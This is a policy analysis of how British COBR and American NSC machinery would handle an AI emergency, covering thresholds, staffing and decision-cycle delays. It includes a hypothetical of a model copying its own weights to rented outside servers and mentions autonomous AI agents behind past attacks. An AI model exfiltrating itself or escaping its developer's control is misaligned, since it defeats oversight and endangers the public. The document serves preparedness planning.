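The attack was less novel than the Prime Minister's announcement suggested. The National Cyber Security Centre had been reporting a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and stressed that the attackers exploited old weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers had become faster and more persistent, and their attacks cost less. A department that can switch off its own websites and keep paying pensions has most of the powers it needs to respond to such an attack, whether a person or an AI is behind it.

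For AI emergencies, the order of events matters more than the outcome, because officials had to choose a level of response on Thursday night and Friday, when the cabinet minister in charge could not publicly name a cause. If officials privately knew no more than he did, a special threshold for "AI incidents" would have been of little use. The criteria that could have worked then were based on effects: which systems were down, whether the intruder was still moving, and whether the department could contain it.

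### Who leads on AI

The advice to activate COBR normally comes partly from the lead department, so it matters whether there is one. A lead department is supposed to monitor its risks, plan for a crisis and choose a senior official who could run the response. It is usually the department with policy responsibility for the subject. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to critical financial services. On that basis, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses AISI, is the obvious choice for AI.

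*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. It defines chronic risks as those that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, and its examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. The 2025 edition of the register also treats AI as chronic, and AI is among the 26 or so risks in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The government's resilience action plan commits it to plan, through a lead department, for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public register. The process for chronic risks, however, assigns no lead departments, on the grounds that these risks cut across government.

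Many of people's worries about AI are chronic in this sense, including its effects on jobs and on public trust in what people see and read. An AI emergency, however, is acute by definition. Classing all AI risks as chronic means that the system covers the slow effects but covers sudden ones only if they fall under another entry.

In early 2026, Members of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, neither promised nor ruled this out in a written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said that the government kept all the register's risks under review, and that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. Members also asked the technology department what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for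 loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied on 5 March in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). He described AISI's research on whether models could evade human control, and a fund distributing up to £27 million for work on alignment, but did not name a committee, plan or lead department.

Ministers do not always describe emergency plans in public, and a classified one may exist. But a minister who could point to a coordinating mechanism would probably have done so, since that was the question. The two answers suggest that the technology department had written the scenario down and that nobody had publicly taken responsibility for leading the response.

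Little in the public record has changed since. The 2026 register came out on 14 July, and its guide still lists AI as a chronic risk. The register's new acute entries include "digital resilience failure", drawn from the CrowdStrike outage, and two on data infrastructure. The guide describes no new entry for loss of control, but it requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, feed into them. An AI-enabled attack on a hospital network would therefore fall under cyber attack, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would also fit an existing entry. No entry clearly covers a model that escapes its developer, or a stolen one that nobody has yet used.

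Burnham has since brought Narayan into the Cabinet as AI minister and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. This makes it clearer whom to call, but it does not give a department the duty to write and rehearse a plan, as designating one would. ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* reported that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called in November 2026 for a dedicated cabinet minister for national resilience. Such a minister could at least force a decision on which department to designate.

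The absence of a lead department would not paralyse the British government. When it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until the Prime Minister's Office picks a department, and the Cabinet Secretary takes charge until he or she appoints someone else. Britain also prepares for common consequences, such as casualties or a loss of power, whatever their cause. But under the Amber Book the lead department deals with the cause of the crisis as well as its main impact, to stop things getting worse. This matters less in a flood, where the cause is rain and nearly all the work lies in the consequences. If an AI model escaped, responders would have little to work on except the cause, at least at first, and a department picked that morning would be starting without a plan.

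### The American ladder

The United States has two escalation routes that converge at the most senior level, and one is the NSC's system of committees. By statute the President presides over the council itself or designates a member to do so. Under Trump's memorandum of January 2025, the National Security Advisor prepares the agenda at the President's direction, and convenes and chairs the Principals Committee. A deputy does the same for the Deputies Committee. The memorandum has no list of thresholds like the Amber Book's. An advisor who takes a telephone call from an AI company seriously can have the department heads talking within hours, but no rule requires the advisor to act on such a call.

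The other ladder, for cyber incidents, does have thresholds. Barack Obama set it up in July 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41. The directive covers events on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the systems they control or the information on them. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An accompanying scale grades incidents from 0 to 5.

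| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect the interests listed above |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on them |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of national government or American lives |

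An incident counts as significant from Level 3 upward. The government can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that coordinates the agencies' work. The Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee or the Cyber Response Group, a standing NSC group of officials who deal with cyber policy, can order one. A group also forms if two or more agencies that take part in the Cyber Response Group request it. One must form when a significant incident hits an infrastructure operator whose failure could be catastrophic, as identified by the Department of Homeland Security. Within the group, the FBI leads on pursuing whoever is responsible, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads on helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence.

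The SolarWinds case shows the ladder in use. Russian intelligence officers had put malicious code into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product, and about 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, revealed the operation on 13 December 2020, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion that day. By 16 December the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office had announced a coordination group under the directive. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit.

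The directive worked for SolarWinds even though nobody died and no public service stopped, because the loss of secrets on that scale plainly harmed national security. This is encouraging for cases of stolen model weights, where the theft itself would be the only visible damage. But the circumstances of SolarWinds were unusually helpful, because a capable security firm had worked out what had happened before the government had to grade the incident, and the government was among the victims. Both conditions might be absent in a theft from a private laboratory.

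Directive 41 still appears to be in force. Biden's administration relied on it in 2024 to respond to the Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies, and neither Trump's memorandum of January 2025 nor his cybersecurity order of June that year revoked it. But it covers only cyber incidents, and no equivalent scale exists for AI incidents outside its definition, such as a model giving someone a workable recipe for a pathogen.

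### A copied model on both ladders

Suppose that an AI company telephones the authorities. A model under test has opened an account, rented servers outside the company and copied its own weights to them. Engineers have shut down the original but do not know whether the copy is running. No service has failed, nobody has been hurt and the press has heard nothing. The table compares the case with the main criteria in each country, assuming that the company tells the British government in one version and the American government in the other.

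| Criterion | First-day answer |
|---|---|
| UK: nationwide consequences | No |
| UK: cascading effects across sectors or borders | Not yet, though the servers may be abroad |
| UK: significant disruption to everyday life | No |
| UK: more than the lead department can coordinate | Probably, if only because no department has been preparing to lead |
| UK: rare event unlike existing plans | Yes |
| UK: high public and political interest | Not until the news gets out |
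| UK: threat of serious harm | Arguable; it depends on what the model can do |
| US: a cyber incident under Directive 41 | Yes; the company's confidential data has left its control |
| US: likely to cause demonstrable harm (level 3) | Not shown; "may" (level 2) is easier to defend |
| US: hits an operator on the Homeland Security list | Probably not |
| US: two agencies ask for a coordination group | They could do so that morning |

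In this case, a sensible official would start with COBR(O), or a meeting of senior officials under another name, to establish what the company knows. The event is unprecedented, it may threaten serious harm, and the rule about doubt points towards activation. But the British thresholds, read literally, place the case nearer the bottom tier than the top, because its consequences so far are low-level, it touches few sectors and it disrupts nobody. That describes an incident for local responders, who could do nothing about this one. The official would be relying on one clear criterion and some judgement, and would have to persuade the Prime Minister's Office to clear diaries for a crisis in which nothing visible had happened.

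In Washington, the case would easily qualify for a place on the scale, but officials would struggle to choose between level 2, for harm the copy may do, and level 3, for harm it is likely to do. On the first day, nobody would have a good estimate of that likelihood. The scale also gives officials guidance based on an attacker's intended consequences, such as stealing data or causing physical damage. That works for a spy or a criminal, but investigators can't infer much about a malfunctioning model's next steps by asking what sort of attacker would behave that way. The provision for two agencies offers a practical way around the problem. If the FBI and CISA both wanted a coordination group, they could ask for one without the National Security Advisor's agreement, and doubts about the grading probably wouldn't stop them. They would need him if the servers turned out to be in a hostile country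 and the question went to the principals.

If a foreign intelligence service had taken the copy and everything else were the same, the malicious source would count towards escalation straight away in Britain. In the US, SolarWinds would provide a precedent, and the case for level 3 would be much easier to make. Both systems would probably respond faster to a theft than to a malfunction. But in either case the urgent job in the first hours is to find the servers and get somebody to switch them off, and there might be less time to do it if the copy is acting on its own.

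Britain could deal with much of this without legislation. When an event meets one of the Amber Book's pre-agreed triggers, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office to activate COBR, and officials could write such a trigger for AI. "A developer cannot account for every running copy of a model above a stated level of capability" would do as a first draft. The company can check this on the day, and the trigger could be met before anyone is hurt. Some department would have to be responsible for the plan that contained it.

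## Who attends, who staffs the response, and how long it can last

Once a government decides to call a meeting, it has to choose who attends, find staff to do the work between meetings, and replace them when they tire.

### Who attends COBR

COBR has no fixed membership. Under the UK government's Amber Book, attendance depends on the agenda and the nature of the crisis, and usually includes ministers and senior officials from the departments concerned. Attendees should be able to commit their department's resources at short notice. If a minister is unavailable, they may send a junior minister with the authority to commit the department, provided the chair agrees.

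The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the secretary of state for the lead department normally chairs COBR(M). The chair must set departmental priorities aside and act for the government as a whole. In an AI emergency, this could be awkward for the technology secretary, because part of their department's job is to help the AI industry grow, and COBR might be discussing whether to make an AI company switch off its main product. A Cabinet Office minister would not have that conflict, but would probably know less about AI.

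Open membership suits AI emergencies because the people needed vary widely from one to the next. Responding to the theft of a model might need the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies, while responding to an attack on hospitals might need the health department. The Amber Book also allows people from operational bodies to attend alongside departmental officials, so ministers could question AISI's testers directly.

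People from outside central government can also attend. The Amber Book gives the devolved and local governments as examples, but its wording does not exclude companies. A developer would know more about its own model than anyone else at the meeting, but would also have the most to lose from the decision. The rules already allow outsiders to be invited to only part of a meeting, so the chair could ask the developer's engineers to answer questions and then leave before ministers decide.

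### The officials behind the meeting

The response continues day and night between meetings. The Amber Book divides the work as follows.

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Lead Minister | Leads the response, usually chairs COBR and answers to Parliament |
| Crisis Senior Responsible Owner | The senior official in charge; advises the Lead Minister, coordinates departments and often chairs COBR(O) |
| COBR Response Director | Runs the central response team, gets papers ready on time and follows up decisions |
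| Chief of Staff | Oversees the secretariat's three cells and chairs the handover between shifts |
| Situation cell | Gathers information and keeps the shared picture of the facts up to date |
| Policy cell | Takes minutes, advises on problems and sorts those that ministers must settle from those that others can |
| Operations cell | Keeps meetings and reports on schedule and manages the 24-hour rosters, security and IT |

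Lawyers, press officers, intelligence analysts and commercial specialists can join the team if needed. Each department involved also runs its own operations centre and may send a liaison officer to sit with the central staff.

The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner can make interim decisions until ministers next meet. The role would be especially important in an AI emergency, because some choices can't wait that long if a model is still running. Under the Amber Book, the official should be senior, know the subject, have experience of crises and be suitably trained. No department has been publicly designated to lead on loss of control, so the job might fall at first to the Cabinet Secretary.

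Few British officials are likely to have both AI knowledge and crisis experience. People who understand the most capable models tend to work at AISI or in companies, while COBR has regularly dealt with floods, terrorism and disease. It would probably be safer to put an experienced crisis manager in charge, with an AI specialist advising them, than to do the reverse. Most of the job is getting departments to act together, which is hard to learn during an emergency.

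### Who attends the NSC

Congress fixes the core of the NSC by statute, and the President can add to it. The council's membership under Trump's memorandum of January 2025 is:

| Status | People |
|---|---|
| Members by statute | President; Vice President; secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and energy; director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy |
| Members added by Trump | Attorney general; interior secretary; White House chief of staff; National Security Advisor |
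| Added for homeland security matters | Secretary of homeland security; Homeland Security Advisor |
| Regular attendees without a vote | Director of National Intelligence; director of the CIA; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; principal deputy National Security Advisor |

The standard list of attendees omits two departments that an AI emergency would probably involve. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cyber agency CISA, has a seat only when the council sits as the Homeland Security Council, the version of the NSC that handles domestic threats. The National Security Advisor can easily add both on the day if he thinks of it, because he decides who attends and can ask for any senior official in the executive branch.

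Someone also has to decide which version of the council should meet. The National Security Advisor and the Homeland Security Advisor are supposed to agree in advance which topics belong to the homeland council. The theft of a model by a foreign spy agency looks like a national security matter, while a model's escape from a laboratory in California looks more like a domestic emergency. If nobody knows who was responsible, either advisor could claim the case or leave it to the other.

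The National Security Advisor is supposed to make sure that departments' views reach the President fairly. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, took on the role temporarily in May 2025, and *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reports that Trump has since made the appointment formal. Rubio therefore convenes and chairs the Principals Committee while also heading one of the departments whose disagreements it is meant to settle. Combining the roles may save time because there is one fewer person to disagree, but a defense secretary who thinks the State Department is wrong has to object in a meeting run by the secretary of state.

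### The staff cuts of 2025

Most NSC policy staff are detailees, career officials on loan from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, usually for one or two years. Curlee, who ran the council's intelligence programmes until the White House dismissed her in April 2025, describes three waves of removals that year. On 22 January the White House told 160 detailees to clear their desks. In April it dismissed several senior directors whom Trump's own team had appointed, including the one for technology. In May Trump removed his National Security Advisor, Mike Waltz, and Waltz's deputy, and dozens more staff lost their posts.

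Curlee's figures for policy staff show how far this departed from earlier practice.

| Administration | Policy staff |
|---|---|
| Clinton | about 100 |
| George W. Bush, after the attacks of September 2001 | about 204 |
| Obama, at its peak | 222 |
| Trump, late in his first term | about 119 |
| Biden, at the end | 186 |
| Trump, June 2025 | fewer than 50 |

Other reports suggest a smaller cut. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the total in May 2025 at about 350 and said that the White House planned to halve it. A source told NPR (2025) that the council would end up about as large as it had been at the end of Trump's first term. The figures probably differ partly because they count different people, since 350 is well above Curlee's figures for policy experts and presumably includes support staff. By her count, though, the council shrank to less than half the size it had been at the end of the first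 term.

The cuts were also uneven. The Middle East team shrank from ten officers to five, while the counterterrorism team and the office of Stephen Miller, the Homeland Security Advisor, grew. According to Curlee, Miller's homeland council also took over cyber matters. An AI-enabled attack might therefore go to the part of the system that still has staff.

The latest headcount Curlee gave, writing in July 2026, was for June 2025, and there is little public information about who now runs the council's own work on AI and cyber. When the White House restructured the council in May 2025, Rubio's deputies were Andy Baker and Robert Gabriel, according to CBS News' *Trump's National Security Council trimmed in restructuring, sources say*.

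Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and Trump also gave him a new Super Intelligence Force to lead. Clayton attends the NSC and the Principals Committee, but under the 2025 memorandum he has no vote in either, so he can't send a question up to the full council by objecting. The memorandum permits Rubio to let him chair the Principals Committee for an AI case, but both men would still have another full-time job.

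### Whether a small staff is enough

Supporters of the cuts wanted to get rid of bureaucracy and duplication by sending most of the NSC's work back to the departments, NPR reported. An official told Axios that the NSC was "the ultimate Deep State", meaning a place where career officials could frustrate an elected president. Aides quoted by Stars and Stripes (2025) said that Trump makes most policy decisions himself and his staff carry them out, so he has little need for deliberative councils.

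The practical argument for a small NSC has some support from earlier administrations. Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, both defense secretaries under Obama, accused his NSC of micromanaging the departments and holding repetitive meetings. Critics called Biden's council slow. In an AI emergency, a few people with direct access to the President might approve a shutdown in an hour, while a larger staff might still be asking agencies for comments. The government's AI testers and cyber specialists also work mainly in the agencies, so a small NSC need not mean a shortage of technical knowledge.

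Curlee objects that agencies left to themselves follow their own preferences, and the President then sees fewer options without realising it. If a copied model were running on servers abroad, the Pentagon might plan to disable them before the State Department had asked the host country to switch them off. The NSC's staff are there to resolve such conflicts before a meeting. They need 12 to 18 months on the job to learn what this requires, such as how the CIA and the Treasury each prepare a decision.

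Some of the damage from the purge was immediate. Departments could not find out whom to call at the White House, and for days or weeks some of Trump's own appointees could not see vital intelligence because the officers who could have arranged access had gone. Curlee also blames the thin staff for failures in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Before the first strikes, the administration had not arranged charter flights or warned the roughly half a million Americans living in the region to leave. It did not urge them to go until two days after the strikes began, when airspace had already closed.

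Curlee was herself dismissed, which gives her a reason to judge the cuts harshly, and her examples vary in strength. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the region's oil, so a larger NSC staff was not needed to raise the possibility. The evacuation is better evidence for her case. Someone has to notice that a military plan will strand civilians and then make another department prepare for it, and a staff with nobody to spare is less likely to do so. But a large staff does not guarantee good planning, as George W. Bush had about 204 policy staff and his administration still failed to plan properly for post-invasion Iraq.

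A small staff is therefore better suited to the first decision in a crisis than to preparation. An NSC of fewer than 50 experts can advise on whether to shut down a data centre immediately, but if they are also handling a war, they are unlikely to have written the plan for the next AI emergency.

### How many people a long response needs

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Two people on 12-hour shifts can cover it for a few days, working at a rate of 84 hours a week each. If everyone works 40 hours a week, it takes just over four people, before allowing for holidays or illness. A response that lasts beyond the first week or so therefore needs about twice as many people per desk.

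If each of the three cells in the COBR secretariat staffed five desks around the clock, the Cabinet Office could start with 30 people but would need about 63 to continue for months. If the NSC assigned all of its 50 or so policy experts to a single emergency, they could staff 11 desks around the clock and would have no time for anything else. The White House has separate duty officers for overnight monitoring, and agencies do most of the operational work, but a long emergency would still quickly exhaust the capacity of a staff that size.

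The British system handles this problem better, at least in its written plans. The Amber Book makes each department's top civil servant responsible for having a group of officials who could lead a crisis response, and the Operations cell plans rosters from the start. Relief shifts of AI specialists are harder to find. If only three people in government can interpret a particular model's logs, they will be exhausted within days, however many policy officials are available. Handovers are also risky, because the incoming shift may hear the previous shift's theory of what went wrong but not the doubts about it.

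### COVID-19 and the change of committees

COVID-19 tested how well COBR could manage a crisis that lasted for years. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, chaired the early ministerial meetings, which began on 24 January 2020. After the first meeting, he told the public that the risk was low. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, did not chair a meeting until 2 March, when ministers agreed an action plan. On 12 March they asked people with symptoms to isolate for seven days, and on 23 March they agreed a national lockdown.

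It was normal for Hancock to chair these meetings, since his department led on pandemics. But Baroness Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, criticised Johnson for not recognising sooner that the emergency needed a prime minister's leadership. She found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, and that acting sooner might have saved more than 20,000 lives (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The response was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett also concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do.

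COBR first met two months before the lockdown, so the country's late response can't be blamed on too high a threshold for convening it. Changing who attended would not have been enough either, because ministers did not grasp how urgent the problem was, though a chair with authority over every department could at least have demanded plans from them sooner. The same could happen in an AI emergency, where the evidence might be a few test results and the harm still hypothetical.

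The lead department was also overstretched. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023) records a lawyer telling Hancock that Mark Sedwill, who was Cabinet Secretary in 2020, thought the health department was neither structured nor resourced for the task. Hancock said that none of his living predecessors had faced anything on that scale. Both men had reasons to defend their records, but the point about resources is plausible. The technology department has much less experience of national emergencies than the health department, which had a long-established role in dealing with disease.

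In mid-March 2020 Johnson set up four groups of ministers, covering health, other public services, the economy and foreign affairs. By early June he had replaced them with two Cabinet committees:

- the COVID Strategy Committee, which he chaired, considered the effects of the virus and of the response to it, and set the overall direction;
- the COVID Operations Committee, which a Cabinet Office minister chaired, settled the detail and made sure that departments carried it out.

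The Amber Book attributes the change to the end of the first acute phase. Reopening schools or supporting jobs for months takes longer preparation than COBR's urgent decisions, and requires regular checks on whether departments have done what they promised. Splitting strategy from operations also means the Prime Minister need not spend time on the details. The UK now uses this arrangement as its planning model for "whole-of-system" crises, which are severe enough to demand a huge, prolonged effort from all of government and society.

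Before standing COBR down, ministers consider whether the response has met its aims, whether the situation is stable, and whether another structure would now manage it better. COBR remains available if things get worse. Hallett recommended that governments plan in advance how they will make decisions in a future pandemic. The case for planning applies equally to AI emergencies, because ministers will be too busy to design committees in the third week of one.

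The US made similar changes outside the usual NSC committees. Trump set up a coronavirus task force in January 2020 under Alex Azar, the health secretary, and put Vice President Mike Pence in charge on 26 February. Both governments started with a health minister in the chair and replaced him with someone more senior within about six weeks. For an AI emergency that might affect several sectors, starting with the more senior chair would make sense.

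### The pandemic directorate that Trump's NSC dissolved

In the US, much of the argument over the early response to COVID-19 was about the loss of the NSC's separate directorate for global health security and biodefense. Obama's NSC had created it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In May 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's National Security Advisor, merged it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The old directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left, and nobody took over his post.

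Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued in March 2020 that closing it had left no clear White House structure to direct the response, and that the country had lost valuable time. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied a few days later that the White House had not dissolved anything. He argued that it had combined three overlapping teams into a stronger one and kept its pandemic experts.

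Each of them was defending a team they had run, and both descriptions of the reorganisation are partly right. Staff continued to work on pandemics, but there was no longer a senior official whose only job was pandemics. It is much harder to establish whether that changed the outcome. Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, reportedly told Trump in late January 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency, so the president was warned even without the directorate. Britain had no equivalent closure and was also slow to respond. A dedicated team might have helped more after the warning, by pressing agencies to prepare tests and supplies.

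Congress later sided with Cameron, creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022 and giving its director a statutory seat on the NSC. But a future president can leave the post empty, and the seat does not come with a staff.

The same choice arises for AI. Merging AI with cyber and biological threats has an advantage, because an AI emergency could easily involve both. With a separate team, one official would clearly be at fault if no plan existed. Clayton's appointment gives the US somebody to hold responsible, but he also has to run the intelligence agencies. He would need a deputy who works on AI preparedness full time and isn't reassigned whenever a foreign crisis begins.

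### When the emergency keeps returning

Investigators could shut down every known copy of an escaped model, and another could still turn up three weeks later. OpenAI similarly found one more version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack after its main shutdown. The Amber Book gives a series of strikes as its example of this kind of rolling crisis.

Unions have to announce strike dates, so the government knows when it will need staff again and can let them rest in between. It would have no such notice of when a hidden copy of a model might become active again. Ministers would also struggle to apply the test for standing COBR down, because quiet servers might mean that the situation is stable or only that nobody has found the remaining copy. Keeping the full response going for months as a precaution would exhaust the people needed if the emergency resumed.

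The COVID committees offer a partial solution. COBR did not meet between 10 May and 22 September 2020, but the two committees and their officials kept working on the crisis during that time. In an AI emergency, an operations committee with a small permanent team could keep the evidence, the contacts at the companies and the list of unresolved questions. COBR would meet again when ministers had to make an urgent collective decision, and the same team would brief it. Andy Burnham's Cabinet committee on AI might then take on the strategy role, so the government would not have to set up another committee.

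Changes of lead department could undo some of this. In a flood, for instance, the environment department leads the response and the local government department leads the recovery. After an AI-enabled attack on hospitals, the lead might move from the technology department, which deals with the model, to the health department, which deals with the patients. If the model then reappeared, the lead might have to move back. It would be simpler to keep one Crisis Senior Responsible Owner throughout, with a named deputy who could take over for weeks at a time.

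The American arrangements are more temporary. The coordination group for the SolarWinds hack lasted about four months, until the White House stood it down in April 2021. If an AI model reappeared after such a group had disbanded, agencies would have to form a new one. Between flare-ups, the NSC's policy coordination committees would normally keep departments working together. NSC staff chair these committees, which meet at the assistant secretary level, below the Deputies Committee. Curlee reports that their regular meetings stopped in early 2025 and had not resumed by July 2026, so a long emergency would probably fall to Rubio, Clayton and the other principals, who have the least time to follow it.

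## How long one round of decisions takes

A decision cycle is one round of gathering information, advising, deciding and issuing instructions. By the second day of a British crisis, a cycle takes about seven hours from the first staff meeting to the ministers' meeting. That may be too slow for some AI emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

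### The COBR timetable

The UK government's Amber Book gives an indicative daily timetable for COBR from day two.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The COBR secretariat holds a short team meeting |
| 1 | Departments send in their reports |
| 2 | The secretariat issues the common information picture, a single summary of the facts |
| 3 | Officials meet as COBR(O) |
| 5 | Departments send in updated reports |
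| 6 | The secretariat issues a second information picture |
| 7 | Ministers meet as COBR(M) |

The next day the sequence starts again. If the secretariat first meets at 7 am, ministers meet at 2 pm.

Even when everything runs on time, ministers work from written facts that are about two hours old, because departments report at hour 5 and ministers meet at hour 7. News that arrives just after hour 5 misses the second picture. If it went through the normal reports, officials would discuss it 22 hours later and ministers 26 hours later. News that could arrive at any time of day would wait an average of 14 hours for a ministerial meeting.

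The timetable is more of a problem for news that seems minor than for dramatic news. An official who hears at 3 pm that a model has made an odd network connection might reasonably leave it for the next morning's report. Officials would report dramatic news sooner, and the Amber Book expects everyone involved to be ready to meet at short notice.

### What a rapid-onset crisis allows officials to skip

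The timetable doesn't apply on the first day. The Cabinet Office, the lead department and the Prime Minister's Office decide how often to meet, and meetings can run around the clock at first. The Amber Book describes its arrangements as adaptable and tells officials to use common sense where those arrangements don't fit an urgent situation.

Several steps can therefore be shorter. Departments can report by telephone, and the secretariat can brief ministers orally. The secretariat should circulate papers as early as it can, but there is no minimum notice period. Officials can also shorten "crisis framing", a structured exercise to agree on what the crisis is and what the government wants to achieve. Departments can start acting before a meeting ends, because the secretariat often displays each action on a screen as ministers agree to it.

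Skipping the officials' meeting and the second information picture saves the most time. Ministers could then meet at about hour 3, or sooner if reports were given orally. The Prime Minister's Office would still have to approve the meeting, someone would have to learn enough to explain the choice, and a minister or official with the authority to act would have to decide.

Skipping the officials' meeting removes a chance for departments to point out that an option is illegal or won't work. The government's scientific advisers also usually meet before COBR, a step missing from the timetable. Ministers can probably manage without these meetings when deciding whether to disconnect one company's test servers, but they would need them before ordering every British hospital to stop using a model.

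### Adding up the delay

The meetings are only part of the time that a response takes. The total is:

total delay = detection + notification + convening + decision + execution

Detection lasts until somebody notices that something is wrong, and notification lasts until the news reaches people who can act on it. Convening is the time spent getting the decision-makers together, decision is the time they spend in discussion, and execution lasts until the instruction takes effect. COBR's timetable covers only convening and decision.

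In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents, so a faster COBR would have made little difference. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the agents in last summer's incidents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement once given their tasks. When nobody is watching, detection can easily take longer than all the other steps combined.

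How much a delay matters depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI system is breaking into computers and the number of compromised systems doubles at a steady rate. After *t* hours, with a doubling time of *d* hours, the number is:

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

If the number of compromised systems doubles every two hours, an attack that starts with 10 would reach 28 by the time officials met at hour three, 113 by the time ministers met at hour seven, and 40,960 after a day. These figures assume that the attack is detected as soon as it starts. Any delay would make the numbers at both meetings higher.

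The table shows how the result changes with the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 hours | Growth in 7 hours | Growth in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 times | 128 times | 16.8 million times |
| 2 hours | 2.8 times | 11 times | 4,096 times |
| 6 hours | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| 12 hours | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 24 hours | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
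| 7 days | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.1 times |

Whether a daily cycle is adequate depends on how much growth the government can accept between decisions. If it can accept the problem doubling, a daily cycle is adequate as long as the problem takes at least a day to double. If it can accept only 10 per cent growth, the problem must take at least about a week to double. If the problem doubles every two hours, even the seven-hour cycle is too slow.

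Real attacks do not grow like this for long, because they run out of vulnerable computers and defenders repair some of them. The two-hour doubling time is an assumption, and some AI emergencies, such as the theft of a single file, do not grow this way. But when an attack does double every two hours, cutting two hours from the total halves the number of compromised systems, whether the saving comes from better monitoring, a shorter meeting or any other step. Governments should therefore start with whichever step is easiest to shorten, which may not be the meeting.

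### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a well-documented case of events overtaking a decision. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reconstructed almost minute by minute the flight of United 93, the last of the four hijacked aircraft.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:28 am | Hijackers probably take over the aircraft |
| 9:34 | Word reaches the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control |
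| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested military help, and learn that people far above them must decide |
| 9:49 | The FAA's national command centre raises the question again, and headquarters still has no answer |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania during a passenger revolt |
| 10:07 | The military's air defence centre for the north-east first hears of the hijacking |
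| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to shoot the aircraft down |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the air defence centre |

Cheney gave the authorisation between 7 and 12 minutes after the aircraft had crashed. It took at least another 16 minutes to reach the air defence centre, where commanders were unsure what it meant and did not pass it to the fighter pilots circling Washington. At 10:39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, that the pilots had the order, but they had never received it.

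Cheney decided quickly, in about the time a baseball batter takes to decide whether to swing, according to one witness, but his decision was never carried out. Most of the delay was in notification. The air defence centre heard about the hijacking 33 minutes after FAA headquarters did, and nobody at headquarters ever asked for military help.

Officials also had trouble getting everyone onto one call. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started a separate conference call before 9:30. Pentagon operators struggled to add the FAA to theirs because of faulty equipment and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. The FAA's representative, who joined at 10:17, had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers. In an AI emergency, the missing participant could easily be a private company, which may have no secure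 line to the government.

Some people lower down acted much faster. At 9:25 the FAA's command centre stopped all departures nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 landed safely. Earlier, Major General Larry Arnold had told a subordinate to launch fighters and "get authorities later", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*.

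Nobody had given Sliney a plan for landing every aircraft, so his success is better evidence that operations staff can make good decisions under pressure than that advance delegation works. But his order was much easier to give than Cheney's, because if he was wrong, the aircraft could take off again.

### Deciding in advance

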